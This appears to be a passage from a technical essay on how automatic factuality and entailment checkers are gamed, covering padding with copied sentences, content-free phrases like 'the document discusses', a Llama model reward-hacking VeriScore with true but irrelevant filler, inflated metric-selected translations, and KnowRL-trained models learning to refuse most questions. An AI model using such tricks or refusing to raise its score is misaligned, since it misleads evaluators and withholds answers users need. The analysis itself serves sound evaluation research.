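Copying the source is the surest way to get a high score, because every sentence entails itself. Even a text made of ten random source sentences is perfectly faithful. Copying the whole document gives perfect coverage too, so an evaluation also needs a length limit or a count of sentences copied word for word.

Copied sentences can also hide an error elsewhere in the text. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, appended random source sentences to summaries with known errors. For four of the six checkers they tested, this often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. This can happen, for example, when a checker averages sentence scores, because the copied sentences raise the mean while the error stays in the text. Using the lowest sentence score instead protects against such padding, but not against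 deletion.

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried phrases with no factual content. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring fifth of summaries, and chose "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence saying that the summary follows from the document. On SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, either phrase alone scored over 0.2 points higher than the actual summaries. Adding one of these phrases to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. In one example, picked for its large effect, AlignScore's score for a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5.

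GPT-4o-mini, prompted as an LLM judge, barely changed its scores in response to these phrases. Few writers would end a summary this way on their own, but the first phrase came from summaries that already scored well, and a model trained on the score could learn to produce similar ones.

True, fluent filler is more likely in practice. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions with more correct facts. A checker called VeriScore compared each claim with web search results. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney about whom few details are available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. In the extreme case, a model would recite the same Wikipedia article in response to every question.

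Their final reward therefore has three parts:

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB.

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. The next table shows averages over six sets of questions, with GPT-4o judging which answers were better.

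| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The answers with the highest precision and the most supported claims were the least preferred. Chen and colleagues found that these answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Adding a relevance term lowered precision by a few points and made the answers slightly better than the untrained model's.

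The size of these gains is uncertain. When Amatya and colleagues retrained this method with a tenth of the training steps, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. Even with the relevance term in the reward, 36% of the biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. Other methods also produced irrelevant claims, and filtering out such claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every model that wrote long answers. These drops are upper limits, because two of the researchers agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals in a sample they checked by hand.

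A high entailment score can mean that a text repeats itself, which readers may dislike. In *For Generated Text, Is NLI-Neutral Text the Best Text?*, Mersinias and Mahowald (2023) had GPT-J, an open language model, continue 50 passages. An NLI model compared each new sentence with every sentence before it. In one condition the system kept only clearly neutral sentences, and in others it favoured entailment or contradiction. Two students rated the continuations from 1 to 5. Neutral continuations scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than unfiltered ones, depending on how random GPT-J's sampling was. In a separate set of GPT-3 texts written with little randomness, the NLI model labelled 29% of redundant passages as entailed, compared with 3% of passages without errors.

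The premise here was the preceding text, which the reader had already seen, and there was no source document, so this doesn't mean that readers want unsupported summaries. A good summary should be entailed by its source, but each sentence should also add something to the ones before it. An NLI model can test for both if it also compares the sentences with one another, as CORE does. That comparison could have caught the repeated advice in *RH-RAG*'s sample report.

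### Circular evaluation

If the critic that guides a loop also scores the result, the evaluation is circular. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) defines circularity as leaking the evaluation signal into the system under test, and notes that this can happen by accident, for instance through training data. When the critic wrongly accepts a claim, the loop leaves the claim in the text and the evaluation reports it as supported.

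Using a different critic helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues measured this in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (2025), using machine translation, where automatic quality scores have a longer history. Their system wrote 20 translations of each sentence and chose one using a metric called COMET. For English to Chinese, the average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4. Scores also rose on several other metrics based on neural networks, which learn from similar data. But they fell by 3.5 and 4.3 points on two older metrics that count matching characters and words. COMET's scores also became inflated compared with human ratings.

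Earlier studies that Pombal and colleagues cite found that people tend to prefer translations chosen this way, so an improvement can be real even when the score exaggerates it. LLM judges had the same weakness. When a judge called Prometheus 2 chose among Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET's fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

The distortion was smaller when a metric only selected the training data than when it chose the final translations. A critic loop is closer to the second case, because the critic's output determines which version of each text is kept, so scores such as *RH-RAG*'s may be inflated too.

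Using the same language model as writer and judge is a separate concern, though it may matter less than people assume. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a test in which answers were based on sources with planted contradictions. Comparing judges across different answers suggested that they treated their own model's answers differently. Comparing judges on the same answer, which is the more relevant comparison, pointed to another explanation. The labels recorded whether an answer had adopted a planted contradiction, while the judges assessed its grounding in the source more broadly. The apparent bias was therefore not evidence that models are lenient towards their own answers.

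### Keeping NLI out of the repair loop

A system can avoid circularity by using one signal to repair text and another to measure it. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett did this in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), where they translated Texas traffic and wildlife laws into logical formulas. A language model translates a rule into a formula, translates the formula back into English, and turns that English into a second formula. A solver, a program that can decide exactly whether formulas are equivalent, then compares the two. If they aren't equivalent, a language model identifies the faulty step and repairs it, up to three times.

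Amrollahi and colleagues use an NLI model to compare the original rule with the English version of the formula, but only after the repairs have finished. They kept the model out of the repair loop to avoid optimising a noisy stand-in for meaning. They count a rule as drifted if the model labels the two texts contradictory or unrelated. Rules that failed the solver's test drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed, but about 16% of the passing rules had also drifted.

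In their counts, across two models and both sets of laws, repair raised the share of rules that passed the solver's test from 57% to 83%, but the share that had drifted fell only from 19.0% to 17.7%. The small drop does not prove that the repairs failed, because some of them changed only the second formula, which is not an input to the NLI model, and the NLI model is unreliable on legal wording. If the loop had revised each rule until the NLI model accepted it, the drift rate would have fallen whether or not the formulas had improved, which would have hidden the difference between the two results.

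One of the researchers read 25 formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful to the original rule, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The remaining four had only minor errors. The solver's test therefore seems to carry some information about meaning, though the sample is too small to say how much.

### When unsupported answers are mostly right

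Enforcing a support check can also remove correct answers. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers and cites the page where it found each answer. A language model checks whether the text of the cited pages supports the answer.

On 41 multiple-choice questions, the check classed 25 answers as supported, of which 22 were right, and 16 as unsupported, of which 15 were right. Support was almost unrelated to correctness. On free-form questions, 8 of 14 supported answers were right, compared with 5 of 12 unsupported ones, a weak difference in the expected direction. The writing model may have learned some answers in training and may have cited the wrong page for others.

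Without the check, the system got 37 of the 41 multiple-choice questions right, an accuracy of 0.902. Withdrawing the 16 unsupported answers would remove 15 right answers and 1 wrong one, leaving 22 of 41 right, or 0.537. The benchmark gives no points for a blank or a wrong answer, so withdrawing an answer can never raise the score. Chauhan therefore reports the verdicts without withdrawing any answers.

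A different scoring rule would change the decision. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. By the same reasoning that sets a critic's threshold, an answer is then worth giving if its probability p of being right satisfies

p > c / (1 + c).

If c is 0, as in this benchmark, the system should always answer. Since 15 of the 16 unsupported answers were right, withdrawing them all would raise the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than 15 points. This calculation counts a right answer without support as fully useful, but it is less useful to a reader who wants to verify it on the cited page, and all 16 answers fail the standard of faithfulness.

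Rewarding abstention creates the opposite risk. KnowRL, another of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. A model trained on this rule scores best by answering only when it is more than two-thirds likely to be right. In several of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model ended up refusing to answer. KnowRL's published model declined most questions on one test, and its score rose because the measure excluded refusals.

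### Safeguards and their limits

The easiest safeguard is a held-out critic, one that plays no part in writing or revising the text. It should be a different kind of model from the critic in the loop. Chen and colleagues used a small Llama model to judge relevance during training and GPT-4o for the final evaluation. But they measured precision with two versions of the same checker, and they acknowledge that their model may have adapted to that checker's quirks. For a loop with a small entailment critic, an LLM judge is a reasonable held-out critic because empty phrases are less likely to raise its score.

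LLM judges, however, can favor claims that are true but unsupported by the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini altered Wikipedia articles that contradicted well-known facts. In 3.1% of cases, the model scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate. This error was rare, but a loop that adds true details from memory could repeatedly get higher scores because of it.

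Human review avoids the critics' shared errors, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends it as the guard against circularity. The reviewers should not see the critic's scores, and their sample must include texts that the critic accepted, because those include the texts that exploit its mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that checking one long answer by hand costs $4. That was too expensive for their experiments, but at that rate a sample of 100 would cost $400. Human review is also an imperfect standard, since the two researchers who checked 300 claims for Amatya and colleagues agreed on 78% of them.

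Coverage targets protect against deletion, but they must be chosen carefully. F1@K depends on K, usually the median number of claims in a pool of answers. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the pool could shift the score of identical answers by more than 0.1. Chen and colleagues consider K too arbitrary and report the number of supported claims instead, but that number still includes filler. A list of required facts is better, provided that the system never sees it. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) modified a question-answering system to suit its LLM judge. The system got near-perfect scores when parts of the evaluation, such as the list of facts or the judge's prompt, leaked or were predictable.

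A shorter text is sometimes better. In a drug leaflet or a legal filing, an invented statement can do far more harm than a missing one, so a team may accept losing some supported claims. Suppose each supported claim adds 1 point to the text's value for the reader and each unsupported claim subtracts c points. If deleting every flagged claim removes three supported claims for every two unsupported ones, as in the Leiden experiment, the deletions improve the text when c is greater than 1.5. Cutting the eight supported claims in the earlier example down to one makes the text worse for any value of c, because those seven deletions remove nothing harmful.
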